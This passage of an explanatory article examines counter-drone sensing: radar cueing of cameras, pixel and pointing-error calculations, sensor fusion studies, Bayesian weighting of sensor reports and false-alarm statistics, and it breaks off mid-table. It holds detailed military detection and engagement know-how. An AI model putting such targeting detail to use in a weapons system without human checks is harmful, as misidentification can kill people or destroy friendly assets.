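# Machine vision in military counter-drone systems: reliability, false alarms and human oversight

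## What a counter-drone system must decide, and where cameras come in

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software, people and weapons to find, identify and stop hostile drones. Official texts call it a C-UAS, for counter-unmanned aircraft system. Armed forces use these systems to protect troops in the field and fixed sites such as airbases. The drones they face range from hand-launched quadcopters to the Shahed-136, a delta-winged Iranian aircraft that flies long distances and explodes on its target. Larger drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fly high enough, and cost enough, for ordinary air defence to deal with them.

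Radar or a radio receiver usually detects the drone first, and a camera then checks the detection. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a short guide to the sensors, describes cameras in this role. A person or a vision detector can examine the image. A vision detector is a trained program that marks suspected drones in a visible-light or thermal image and gives each a confidence score.

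### Why small drones are hard for conventional air defence

Engineers designed conventional air-defence radar for large, fast aircraft. A radar measures how quickly an object approaches or recedes by the Doppler shift, the change in frequency of the returning wave. Crews normally set it to filter out slow returns, because hills, trees and birds produce so many of them, but this also hides slow drones. Watling and Bronk (2024), who watched air-defence crews in Britain and the United States, report in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, that when a crew lets the radar show objects slow enough to include small drones, the display fills with false returns and the crew's workload rises sharply. Even then, the filter can discard a drone that hovers or flies across the beam, because its distance from the radar hardly changes (*μDopplerTag*,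 2026).

Low flight makes this worse. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reports that most small drones fly below 100 metres, where the radar also picks up many echoes from the ground. Tilting the antenna upwards reduces these echoes but risks missing the drones. Low flight also keeps drones out of the radar's line of sight until they are fairly close, so a force would need many radars to cover a front. Each radar transmits, and Watling and Bronk estimate that an enemy can detect most of them from 1.5 times the radar's own detection range.

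In August 2023, Watling and Bronk used Ukrainian systems to count between 1,000 and 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones over Ukrainian positions per day. Ukraine eventually ran too short of interceptor missiles to use them routinely on such targets.

### One radar track, from first report to decision

The US Department of the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, sets out a sequence of detecting, identifying, deciding and engaging, with tracking alongside. It helps to treat classification as a separate step and add a final check, for seven steps in all: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, engage and assess.

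Suppose a radar at an airbase receives an echo from 10 km away, about 90 metres above the ground. This is a detection, and the crew knows only that something at that location reflected the signal. When the software attributes a series of echoes to one moving object, the crew has a track, which includes the object's course and speed. In this case, the object is heading straight towards the base at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour).

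The radar then passes the position to a camera as a cue. A radar that steers its beam electronically can hold several suspicious tracks at once, rank them and cue cameras to each, according to DSIAC's *Detection and Classification of Small UAS for Threat Neutralization*, a technical summary from a US defence information centre. The camera turns and zooms in, and the vision detector or a person classifies the object as a drone, bird, balloon or crewed aircraft. Watling and Bronk would have the crew also work out the drone's task from its radio emissions, flight path and silhouette, because a quadcopter watching a position calls for a different response from a munition about to dive on it. Long thin wings suit reconnaissance, for example, while a delta wing is common on one-way attack drones.

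Identification establishes whose drone it is and whether it is hostile. In the Army's account, the next decision is whether to engage the drone and with which effector, meaning a jammer, gun, missile, laser, interceptor drone or other means of stopping it. While one weapon engages, other sensors keep tracking the drone in case the weapon misses.

It can be hard to tell whether jamming has worked. A drone that loses its radio link may fly home, go to a preset point or hover, according to *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2026 costing of base defences by the US Congressional Budget Office. So a hovering drone might have been stopped by the jammer, or it might still be filming the runway.

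CBO conservatively puts the range of a counter-drone radar at about 10 km, and puts that of a visible-light camera at up to 3.2 km in good light. Small drones typically fly at 20 to 45 miles an hour, according to a US military handbook described in *Small Drones, Big Problems* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026). At 45 miles an hour, the drone in the example would reach the base about eight minutes after the first radar echo, but only 2 minutes 40 seconds after coming within the camera's range. A thermal camera, with a range of 2.1 km, gives about 1 minute 45 seconds. Classification by camera, identification, the decision and the engagement must all fit into the time after the drone comes within camera range, unless another sensor has allowed some of these steps to be completed earlier.

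### What each sensor measures and where it goes wrong

No sensor covers every case, which is why CBO and Watling and Bronk both recommend mixing them. The ranges below are CBO's upper estimates.

| Sensor | What it measures | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflected radio waves: direction, distance, speed | Longest range (about 10 km); works in the dark | Reports birds or swaying trees as drones; drops hovering drones |
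| Radio-frequency receiver | Control, video and telemetry signals | Sends out nothing; can recognise the model and locate the operator (about 4 km) | Misses drones that send no signal; takes other radios for drones |
| Acoustic | Noise of motors, propellers and airflow | Cheap, sends out nothing, needs little power | Confuses background noise with drones; short range; one microphone gives only a direction |
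| Visible-light camera | Reflected light: shape, colour, payload | Most detail for classification (about 3.2 km) | Loses drones in fog, rain, dust or darkness; takes birds and tricks of light for drones |
| Thermal camera | Heat contrast between object and background | Works without any light (about 2.1 km) | Loses the drone when its temperature nearly matches the background; little detail |

"Thermal cameras" here means mid-wave and long-wave infrared cameras, which detect heat the object itself gives off. Short-wave infrared cameras need an outside light source, though moonlight or city lights may be enough.

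A radio receiver scans for the signals that pass between a drone and its operator, and compares features such as frequency, bandwidth and timing with a library of known drones. It therefore misses a drone that exchanges no radio signals with its operator. A drone that follows waypoints stored before take-off needs no control link, and one that trails a thin fibre-optic cable receives commands and sends video through the cable. CBO reports that both Russia and Ukraine can now control some drones in these ways. Watling and Bronk argued in 2024 that a self-navigating scout must still transmit if its owner wants live pictures. That is still a fair point about scouts without a cable, but an attack drone on a stored route may have no pictures to send, so a receiver may not detect it.

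The receiver can also report drones that aren't there. During a large US exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk saw a counter-drone system classify all of the friendly troops' personal radios as drones. It promptly knocked out the squadron's communications.

Radar confuses small drones with birds because they fly at similar speeds and, as *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes, have similar radar cross-sections (roughly, how large an object appears to a radar). But spinning propellers and flapping wings each add their own pattern of small frequency shifts, the micro-Doppler signature, to the echo of the body. In *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, Rahman and Robertson (2018) measured three drone models and four bird species with radars at 24 and 94 GHz and found that the signatures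 distinguished the drones from the birds at both frequencies.

A drone's spinning blades shift the frequency of a radar echo even when the drone is hovering. The speed of a blade tip is 2π times the rotation rate times the blade length. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection* gives the example of a 67 mm blade turning 95 times a second, whose tip moves at about 40 metres per second. The Doppler shift is twice the speed divided by the wavelength, which is 3.19 mm at 94 GHz, so the tip shifts the echo by up to about 25 kHz in each direction as it swings towards the radar and away again.

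Micro-Doppler can't always distinguish drones from birds, because plastic drone blades are thin and nearly transparent to radar, which makes their signature weak. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar* also states that a radar can normally classify an object only at a shorter range than it can detect it. Between those ranges, the radar can track an object but not classify it. A camera can help there if it has the range and the weather allows.

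### What a vision detector is and how it learns

A vision detector takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. It learns from examples rather than from written rules about rotors or wings. People collect thousands of pictures, draw a box around every object of interest and label each box. During training, the detector predicts boxes and labels for these pictures, and a training program measures how far the predictions are from the human ones and adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many passes through the pictures, the developers test the detector on others that they held back.

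*Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) surveys the image datasets that researchers use to train and test drone detectors. One of them, Anti2, has 1,688 boxes around drones, 1,444 around birds, 1,406 around helicopters and 1,320 around aeroplanes. Another, DUT Anti-UAV, divides 10,000 images into 5,200 for training, 2,600 for adjusting the detector during development and 2,200 for testing.

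Drones often appear tiny in camera images. In the ARD-MAV dataset, the average drone fills 0.02% of a 1920 by 1080 image, or roughly 20 by 20 pixels, and the smallest measures 6 by 3 pixels. At that size the rotors aren't visible, and the detector has to rely on a small blur and its surroundings.

A detector can identify only the kinds of object that people labelled in its training data. The Anti2 dataset has no balloons, so a detector trained only on it will either classify a balloon as a drone, bird, helicopter or aeroplane, or not detect it at all.

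Training pushes the confidence score up for pictures that resemble the labelled drones and down for the rest, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the object is a drone. It can be read that way once someone has compared scores with outcomes and found that about nine in ten of the boxes scoring 0.9 contained drones. Engineers call this calibration, and it holds only for conditions like those of the comparison. Nearly three in ten of the labelled objects in Anti2 are drones, so a score calibrated on such a mixture would be far too high over an airbase where almost everything in the sky is a bird. A drone may also be present when there is no box, because it is behind a tree or too faint to register.

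### Counting the errors

Someone sets an alarm threshold, the score above which the system reports a drone. The system's mistakes can then be counted. The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, the system observes 1,000 tracks over ten hours, and 50 of them are drones. The base rate, meaning the share of observed objects that are drones before any classification, is therefore 5%.

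| | Drone | Not a drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a drone | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| System reports nothing | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real drones that the system fails to report, which here is 5 of 50, or 10%. It often appears in papers as the false negative rate.

The false alarm rate is how often the system reports non-drones as drones. Here it is 95 of 950 non-drone tracks, or 10%. The same 95 errors are also 9.5 false alarms an hour, so the rate means little without its unit.

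The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, here 95 of 140, or 68%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this system correctly classifies 90% of drones and 90% of everything else, while the operator finds that about two in three alarms are false. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were drones and the error rates stayed the same, the false discovery rate would fall to 10%.

### Classification and identification

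Suppose the object on the radar track is a quadcopter that a friendly infantry company launched a few minutes ago. The radar tracks it, the camera finds it, and the vision detector marks it as a drone with a score of 0.97. All of that is correct, but shooting the drone down would be a mistake. This detection would still count among the 45 successes in the table.

Classification is deciding what kind of object a track is. Identification is deciding whose it is and whether it is hostile, which an image may not show. The Army manual warns that both sides may fly the same model. A sharper camera helps determine the make and the payload, such as a grenade under the fuselage, but a commercial quadcopter looks the same whoever bought it. Radar has a similar limitation. *μDopplerTag* notes that drones from one manufacturer can have barely distinguishable radar signatures, and proposes putting stickers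 on the blades to give each drone its own signature.

Crewed aircraft identify themselves with identification friend or foe (IFF), a transponder that returns a coded reply when a friendly system interrogates it. Watling and Bronk think larger drones could carry one too, with codes that change about every 24 hours in case the enemy recovers a wreck. Most quadcopters lack the lifting capacity or the power for one, and most of the passive sensors that would find them cannot interrogate a transponder anyway. They also think central tracking doesn't work, because too many separate units launch too many drones.

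The remaining information comes mostly from outside the image. The Army uses the term procedural identification for sorting aircraft by where, when, how high and in which direction they fly. A unit that expects a friendly drone on a given route at a given time can hold its fire. This method fails when drones return by an unplanned route, perhaps because of jamming. For returning scout drones, Watling and Bronk suggest a signal that identifies them as friendly and changes every hour, though they concede that it would not be entirely reliable.

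What crews may do about a drone that nobody can identify then depends on the standing order. Under the Army's "weapons tight" status, they may engage only drones they have identified as hostile, so the infantry company keeps its quadcopter. Under "weapons free", they may engage any drone they have not positively identified as friendly, so a correct classification may be enough for the company to lose its quadcopter.

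## Adding a camera to radar and combining what the sensors report

A lens powerful enough to show a small drone at 1 km covers only a small part of the sky, so the camera needs a cue from the radar. The system converts the radar's position into a camera direction, turns and zooms the camera, searches the image, follows the drone from frame to frame, and sends a class and a confidence score to the command software. If one of these steps fails, the operator may see only empty sky, just as they would if the radar track were false.

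### Calibration and the cue

A radar gives an object's position in metres from its antenna, while a camera gives it in pixels from the corner of an image. Calibration finds the conversion between the two. As *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains, engineers collect a set of points that both sensors can detect and solve for a matrix that turns each radar position into a pixel position. In its standard form the conversion is

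s · (u, v, 1) = P · (x, y, z, 1)

where (x, y, z) is the radar position, (u, v) is the pixel, P is a matrix with three rows and four columns, and s is a scale factor that grows with distance. To check the result, they compute the reprojection error, which is the root-mean-square distance in pixels between where the matrix puts the points and where they actually appear in the image.

An error in pixels means little without the zoom setting. If engineers calibrate with a lens that spreads 60 degrees across 1,920 pixels, an error of 5 pixels is about 0.16 degrees. If the camera then zooms in until 640 pixels span 2 degrees, the same angle covers 50 pixels, several times the width of a distant drone.

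The points can come from corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that return a strong radar echo and that a camera can also detect. Someone has to prepare the site and reposition the reflectors by hand. Other methods match natural features of the scene. A radar and a camera on a vehicle can also calibrate from their own movement, because both should measure the same motion, but this doesn't work for a fixed pair at an airbase. *A 4D Radar Camera Extrinsic Calibration Tool* (2025) cites a method with purpose-built targets that was accurate to 0.33 degrees in controlled conditions. Accuracy will probably be worse on a mast that sways in the wind.

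Calibration faults tend to cause errors that follow a pattern. If drones appear left of centre every time the radar cues the camera, the camera's zero direction is probably off. If the mast leans, the camera points too high on one side of the base and too low on the other. Misses that scatter in all directions are more likely to come from noise in the radar's measurements.

The cue that points the camera is a short message. According to the UK government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, many European systems now use SAPIENT, a message standard that the UK Ministry of Defence has adopted for counter-drone systems and that NATO is using as the basis of its own. The 2023 *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), since replaced by the British standard BSI Flex 335, defines a LOOK_AT command, which directs a steerable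 sensor to a location or to a cone around a given range and bearing. A radar report can also include the drone's predicted position and the time the prediction applies to. That field is optional, but without it the camera turns to the drone's last reported position.

A cue from a radio receiver or a microphone may give only a direction. The camera can turn that way, but the right zoom depends on the distance.

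### Pixels on target

A drone of width w at range R spans an angle of about w/R, measured in radians. Dividing by the angle that one pixel covers gives the number of pixels across the drone:

pixels = width / (range × angle per pixel)

If a camera's image is 640 pixels wide and spans 2 degrees (0.0349 radians), each pixel covers 0.0000545 radians. A quadcopter 0.35 m wide at a range of 500 m is then 0.35 / (500 × 0.0000545), or about 13 pixels across. The table lists the result for longer ranges, along with two quantities that matter for aiming.

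| Range | Pixels across the drone | Width of sky in the image | Time for a drone crossing at 20 m/s to go from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 13 | 17 m | 0.4 s |
| 1 km | 6 | 35 m | 0.9 s |
| 2 km | 3 | 70 m | 1.7 s |

At 3.2 km, CBO's upper estimate of a visible-light camera's range, the same drone would be 2 pixels wide in this image. That would give a detector little information, so a range like that would require a bigger drone, a narrower field of view or a camera with more pixels.

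The equation also works backwards. Chu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ISAC and Vision Fusion for Fine-Grained Low-Altitude Target Recognition*, simulated a mobile-phone base station that doubles as a radar and cues a camera beside it. They wanted 40 pixels across each target in an image 1,920 pixels wide, enough to distinguish one model of drone from another, and set the zoom by

field of view = 2 × arctan(image width in pixels × target width / (2 × range × pixels required))

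For the 0.35 m drone, the formula gives a field of view of 19 degrees at 50 m and 1.6 degrees at 600 m, their longest range. The formula uses the target's width, but the target has not yet been classified, so the software has to assume a width.

Detection depends on how many pixels the drone covers in the image the detector searches. Many detectors first shrink every image to 640 by 640 pixels, so a drone 40 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image becomes only about 13 pixels wide. Cutting the image into tiles and searching each at full resolution avoids this but requires more computing. Error rates generally rise as the drone gets smaller in the image, and the next section covers them by target size.

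### How pointing error limits the zoom

Zooming in puts more pixels on the drone but narrows the field of view, so the direction from the radar has to be more accurate. The drone is in the image only if the total pointing error is less than half the field of view, or 1 degree for a 2-degree view.

The calibration error, the radar's bearing error and the drone's movement since the radar cue must together stay within that degree. Calibration might use up 0.33 degrees, as in the controlled test above. If the radar's bearing is off by another 0.5 degrees in the same direction, 0.17 degrees remain, or 3 m at a range of 1 km. A drone crossing at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 0.15 seconds, so unless the software predicts its movement, a cue 0.2 seconds old could leave the drone outside the camera's view. Prediction helps less when the drone turns than when it flies straight.

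To put 40 pixels across the drone at 1 km, the 640-pixel camera has to narrow its view to 0.32 degrees, which leaves a margin of 0.16 degrees on either side. The calibration error alone is twice that margin, so the radar cannot aim the camera precisely enough. The camera has to start with a wider view, find the drone, centre it using its own image and then zoom in. In the 2-degree view the drone is 6 pixels across, so the detector has to be able to find it at that size.

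The camera could instead search the 2-degree area in small steps at full zoom. With square images, this would take about 39 views. If each view took half a second, the drone would fly nearly 400 m during the search. A sensor with more pixels is a better solution, because 1,920 pixels across the same 2 degrees would make the drone 19 pixels wide.

Chu and colleagues' simulation doesn't test how radar error or delay affects the pictures, because they aimed the virtual camera using the target's recorded position and paused the simulation clock while they did so.

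Some systems add a fixed wide-angle camera that can find drones without a cue from another sensor. Each pixel covers so much sky that distant drones are hard to detect. In *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022), a fish-eye camera with an image 1,024 pixels wide could direct the steerable cameras to drones only up to about 50 m away. Beyond that, the drone looked so small that a noise filter removed it. The camera could record images more than three times as wide, but the extra computing would have slowed the whole system. Even with a modern camera that has a 3,840-pixel-wide image and an 84-degree diagonal view, the 0.35 m drone would be only about 2 pixels wide at 500 m.

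### Searching the image and following the drone

Once the camera points the right way, the vision detector searches each frame. The choice between a visible-light and a thermal camera affects both the pixel count and the weather the camera works in. Jahan, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection*, worked with visible-light cameras that record 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and a thermal camera that records 1,280 by 1,024. If the views were equally wide, a drone would be a third as many pixels wide in the thermal image.

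Tracking software then links the boxes from successive frames. It predicts where the drone should appear next, looks for a box nearby and usually waits for several matches before it reports anything, which removes many one-frame errors. Simple trackers match boxes that overlap, which can fail with a small, fast drone. At 20 metres per second and 25 frames a second, a drone moves 0.8 m between frames, which at 1 km is 15 pixels in the 2-degree view. If the camera is still and the drone is 6 pixels wide, successive boxes don't overlap. The operator would then see several short tracks instead of one long one, or a track that jumps from the drone to a passing bird.

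An event camera records changes in brightness instead of frames. Each pixel works independently and reports only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount, with timing accurate to about a microsecond. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras*, a 2025 survey by Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues, explains that this nearly eliminates motion blur, lets the camera cope with a drone against a bright sky and produces no data from a still background. Rain, snow and poor light remain difficult, and birds and insects also trigger the pixels. When the camera turns to follow a cue, the whole background moves across the sensor, so the software has to separate that motion from the drone's. Most drone work with event cameras has been at fairly short range, but *EventRadar* (2026) describes outdoor recordings of drones at 700 m to 1.5 km, with more than 13,000 labelled boxes. It compares methods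 by running each on those recordings, which makes the comparisons repeatable but doesn't show whether a live radar cue would have put the drone in view.

### What the command software receives

The detector can run beside the camera or on a central computer. Uncompressed video from the 1,280 by 1,024 thermal camera, at 25 frames a second and 8 bits per pixel, needs about 260 megabits a second, while a message with a position, a class and a confidence needs a tiny fraction of that. The SAPIENT guidance favours processing at the sensor for this reason, but acknowledges that it can produce false alarms and errors, which a central program then has to resolve by comparing sensors. That program receives only the messages, so if the camera's detector discards a faint smudge, nobody can later compare it with the radar track unless the system also stores the video.

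A SAPIENT detection report has one field for the probability that the object is real and others for its possible classes, each with its own probability. It can also link to a snapshot for the operator. All of these are optional, so two products can both comply with the standard even if only one sends probabilities. In separate status messages, a sensor can report what area it is covering, which parts of that area are hidden by obstacles, and whether rain or poor light has degraded it. These messages help the command software distinguish a camera that searched the right place and found nothing from one that couldn't have found anything.

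Companies demonstrated several such combinations in 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Axon Vision links its AI system with Czech radar*, the Israeli company Axon Vision connected its thermal detection system to a radar from Retia and command software from TSG in the Czech Republic. The company claims that in an open-field trial the systems exchanged information in real time, showed the drones on one display and performed stably. It gave no ranges, miss rate or false alarm rate.

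Cambridge Pixel makes a similar claim about a military exercise in Romania in April 2026. It says its software combined radar, camera and other sensor inputs into one picture for SPX Technologies' BlackTalon counter-drone system, using SAPIENT to connect products from different suppliers. Putting all the inputs on one screen takes real engineering work, and integration often fails at that step. A buyer would still want to know how many radar cues brought the drone into the camera's view, how long that took and at what range.

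### Fusing images, features or decisions

Fusion means combining evidence from several sensors into one result. A system can combine the raw images, the numbers a neural network computes from them, or the finished detections.

Image-level fusion, also called early fusion, merges a visible and a thermal picture into one before the detector searches it. The simplest method averages the two pixel by pixel. Each pixel must show the same point in both pictures, or the result contains a double image, called a ghost. Jahan and colleagues report that poor alignment also affects other methods. For example, putting the thermal picture into the brightness channel of the colour picture smears the colours if the two are misaligned.

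Two lenses can't be in the same place, so some misalignment is built in. Suppose they are 20 cm apart and engineers have aligned the pictures on the horizon. A drone 35 cm wide at a range of R metres then appears shifted between the pictures by 0.2/R radians and spans 0.35/R radians, so the shift is 57% of its width at any distance. The radar's distance measurement could also be used to align the pictures at the drone's actual range, which would remove the shift.

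To reduce such errors, Jahan and colleagues stretched and shifted the visible picture to fit the thermal one, then merged the two with a filter that preserves edges. Detection on the fused pictures scored 97.65% on mAP@50, a standard measure for detectors, about two percentage points more than on the visible pictures alone. This measure counts a box as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn box by at least half of the area the two cover together. It then averages precision, the share of boxes that are correct, across alarm thresholds. Their second method also gave more weight to whichever camera looked more reliable, and found 98.64% of the drones. But each of the 147,417 pictures in the dataset contains exactly one fixed-wing drone, photographed from another aircraft. Because the dataset has no birds and no empty sky, the test can't show how often either method would raise a false alarm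 over an airbase.

Feature-level fusion happens inside the neural network. Chu and colleagues ran one network on the cropped camera image and another on the radar's micro-Doppler signature. Each network summarised its input as a list of numbers, called features. They joined the two lists and trained a final classifier on the result. This method can pick up combinations, such as a dark blob with fast blades, that neither sensor could classify alone. It needs training data in which both sensors recorded the same object at the same moment, and such data is scarce. The simulation supplied 6,000 such pairs, but they come from only 50 five-second flights, covering ten kinds of drone and bird at five starting distances. Each flight supplied 120 frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent examples is far smaller.

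In decision-level fusion, or late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system combines their outputs. The sensors don't have to line up pixel by pixel, and a supplier can replace one sensor without retraining the other's detector. *Detection and Classification of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Camera and Radar* describes a small system that does this with a camera and a radar on two cheap computers, pairing detections that fall within a set time window. If such a window is too short, the software misses real pairs, and if it is too long, the software may pair a drone's echo with a picture of a bird.

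*Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones*, a master's thesis at Mississippi State University (Nucum, 2025), proposes decision-level fusion for the harder problem of drones that resemble birds. Nucum modelled the micro-Doppler signatures of quadcopters, birds and bird-like drones and used the models to generate synthetic training data for four types of radar classifier. For the camera, Nucum retrained the image detector YOLOv10 on drones and birds. The proposed system combines the detector's output with that of a neural network for the radar signatures. Nucum then collected real radar signatures and pictures of all three kinds of flyer to test the system. Real data matter because synthetic signatures contain only the effects their author chose to model. The thesis also raises a problem for fusion in general, since a drone built like a bird may mislead both sensors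 at once.

### Early against late fusion: the Udine comparison

De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026), in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, compared the two approaches at the University of Udine in Italy. They mounted a visible-light camera and a thermal camera on one drone and filmed a second drone from 5, 25 and 60 m away, against sky and trees, at three times of day and three zoom levels.

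For early fusion, the researchers replaced the blue channel of the colour picture with the thermal picture. Blue light scatters most in air and adds the least contrast, and a three-channel picture fits an ordinary, unmodified detector. They trained the same type of detector on 300 pictures of each kind and tested it on 100. Recall in the table is the share of drones found, or 100% minus the miss rate.

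| Input to the detector | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 97.9% | 91.7% | 97.0% |
| Thermal only | 89.0% | 80.8% | 89.8% |
| Early fusion: red, green, thermal | 95.9% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Early fusion: PIAFusion, an existing neural network | 96.2% | 76.4% | 84.6% |

Detection was clearly better with their fused pictures than with the thermal ones, but hardly better than with the visible ones. If each test picture shows one drone, fusion raised recall by about three drones in 100 compared with the visible camera alone. Precision fell by two percentage points. PIAFusion did much worse than the visible camera alone. So adding a sensor can make a detector worse if merging the pictures blurs or hides what the better sensor recorded.

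For late fusion, De Zan and colleagues ran separate detectors on the visible and thermal pictures. When two boxes had centres less than 50 pixels apart, the software merged them, weighting the position by confidence and keeping the larger width and height. Boxes without a partner stayed as they were. They then scored both approaches on 400 aligned image pairs:

| Approach | mAP@50 | Recall | F1 |
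|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 75.7% | 83% | 77.8% |
| Late fusion | 72% | 77% | 73.7% |

F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure that is low if either is low. Early fusion did best on all three measures and needed about half the computation, because it runs one detector instead of two. De Zan and colleagues still recommend late fusion for nights when the visible-light image is useless, and for poorly aligned cameras.

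The paper doesn't make clear whether the 400 pairs include the 300 used for training. It gives no scores for either camera alone on these pairs, so it can't show that late fusion beats a single camera. It also doesn't explain why early fusion fell from 97.8% in the first test to 75.7% in the second.

For air defence, the short distances are the bigger limitation. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 m in three seconds, so the decision to shoot should be made well before it gets that close. At 1 km, the drone looks about 17 times smaller than at 60 m through the same lens, and there is far more haze in between. The paper pools results from all distances, so it doesn't show whether early fusion's lead shrank between 5 and 60 m.

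The ranking could well reverse at longer range. A misalignment of 6 pixels barely matters when the drone fills 100 pixels, but it completely separates the two images of a drone 6 pixels wide. Late fusion would have trouble too, because the 50-pixel merging distance corresponds to 2.7 m in the 2-degree view at 1 km, so the software might merge a drone with a bird flying next to it. The Udine results support early fusion for well-aligned cameras on a drone chasing another at close range, but they don't settle the choice for a camera on an airbase mast.

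### Weighing two sensors with Bayes' rule

De Zan and colleagues gave each merged box the higher of its two confidence scores. If both detectors score an object 0.6, the result is 0.6, the same as if only one had detected it, so this method ignores the agreement between them. Bayes' rule accounts for that agreement, and its simplest form uses odds. Odds of 1:1000 mean one drone for every thousand other objects.

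Each sensor's report has a likelihood ratio: the probability of that report if the object is a drone, divided by its probability if the object is something else. If a camera reports 95% of drones as drones and also 1% of other objects, its ratio is 95. A radar that reports 80% of drones and 4% of other objects has a ratio of 20. When the sensors' errors are independent, the rule is

odds after both reports = odds before × radar ratio × camera ratio

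The odds that the object is a drone start at 1:1000. The radar's report raises them to 20:1000, a probability of about 2%. The camera's report then raises them to 1,900:1000, or 1.9 to 1, which is a probability of 66% (1.9 divided by 2.9). There is still about a one in three chance that the object isn't a drone, even though two good sensors reported one, because drones were so rare in the first place.

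Published results suggest that combined ratios in the thousands, like the 1,900 in the example, are a generous assumption. In *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, a thesis based on 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks over Birmingham, England, a radar classified more than 98% of drones correctly when it could detect their rotors and about 90% when it couldn't. If it did equally well on birds, the ratios would be at least 49 and about 9. For a radar and camera together, *A Deep Learning Approach for Drone Detection and Classification* reports field results of 98% for drones and 94% for birds. If these are the shares classified correctly, the combined ratio is 98/6, or about 16. Starting from odds of 1:1000, that makes the probability of a drone less than 2%.

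A confidence score must be converted before it can go into the rule. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, recommends first calibrating each detector's scores, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted to held-out data. The calibrated scores still reflect how common drones are in that data, so this base rate must then be removed. In the Anti2 dataset, the odds of a drone are about 0.4 to 1. A score of 0.9 calibrated on that dataset means odds of 9 to 1, so the image multiplied the odds by only about 22. Over an airbase where the odds start at 1 to 1000, the same score means a probability of about 2%.

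If a camera is aimed at the right place and detects no drone, that is evidence against a drone. The camera in the example misses 5% of drones and correctly reports no drone for 99% of other objects, a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. If it detected no drone after the radar's report, the probability of a drone would fall from 2% to 0.1%. But if a bad cue had pointed the camera at empty sky, the probability should stay at 2%. Software that can't distinguish the two cases will dismiss real drones because the camera was aimed at the wrong place.

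### When sensors share their mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the camera's errors are independent of the radar's, and often they aren't. For example, large birds that fly steadily and hardly flap may look like drones on radar and, at long range, on camera too.

Suppose there are 100 drones among 100,000 other objects, and the radar reports 80 of the drones and 4,000 of the other objects. The camera confirms 76 of the 80 drones, or 95%. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the 4,000 other objects, there are 40 false alarms, and 76 of the 116 alarms (66%) are real. But if the 4,000 are mostly birds that resemble drones, the camera might wrongly confirm 9.5% of them, or 380, and only 76 of the 456 alarms (17%) are real. The ratio of the camera's correct confirmation rate to its false confirmation rate is 95 in the first case and 10 in the second. A test of the same camera on ordinary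 birds would still give a ratio of 95.

Bird-like drones, which Nucum studied, can cause the opposite error, in which the radar and the camera both classify a real drone as a bird. Two vision detectors trained on the same pictures may also miss the same drones. Fog can hide a drone from both visible and thermal cameras. An opponent can also try to deceive two sensors at once, which the section on deliberate interference covers.

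Software can also create false agreement by counting the same evidence more than once. Ten frames of one bird are not independent observations, but if each has a ratio of 2 and the software multiplies them all, the result is 1,024. This can also happen across computers. If one program fuses the radar and camera reports and another adds the camera's report again, the 66% in the example becomes more than 99%. A fused SAPIENT report can list the detections that went into it, which would let the second program avoid the mistake, but this field too is optional.

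To find the camera's real ratio, a unit has to test the camera on tracks the radar has already reported, and work out afterwards which of them were drones. The unit needs to know what share of the radar's false tracks the camera also classifies as drones, which a test on a general collection of bird pictures doesn't measure.

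## How often vision detectors miss drones or mistake other objects for them

Published miss rates for vision detectors range from under 2% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on which images the researchers used. The low figure comes from Jahan and colleagues' fusion tests, in which every image contained one fixed-wing drone. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center got the high figure when they trained a detector on thermal video from Hamburg and tested it on footage from a different camera.

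### How researchers score a detector

The mAP@50 scores in the fusion tests depend on how far the detector's box overlaps the one a person drew. The measure of overlap is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

Most tests accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5, which is a strict requirement for small drones. Suppose a person labels a drone with a box of 6 by 6 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The boxes share 16 pixels and cover 56 in total, so the IoU is 0.29. The test counts this as both a false alarm and a missed drone, although an operator looking at the box would see the drone. The same two-pixel error on a 60-pixel box gives an IoU of 0.88. For this reason, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of visible-light detection in different seasons and weather, also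 reports results at a looser threshold of 0.25.

The next step is to rank the boxes by confidence score and calculate precision at each point down the list. In this invented example, the test pictures contain four drones:

| Score of box | On a drone? | Precision so far | Drones found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 100% | 2 of 4 |
| 0.6 | No | 67% | 2 of 4 |
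| 0.4 | Yes | 75% | 3 of 4 |

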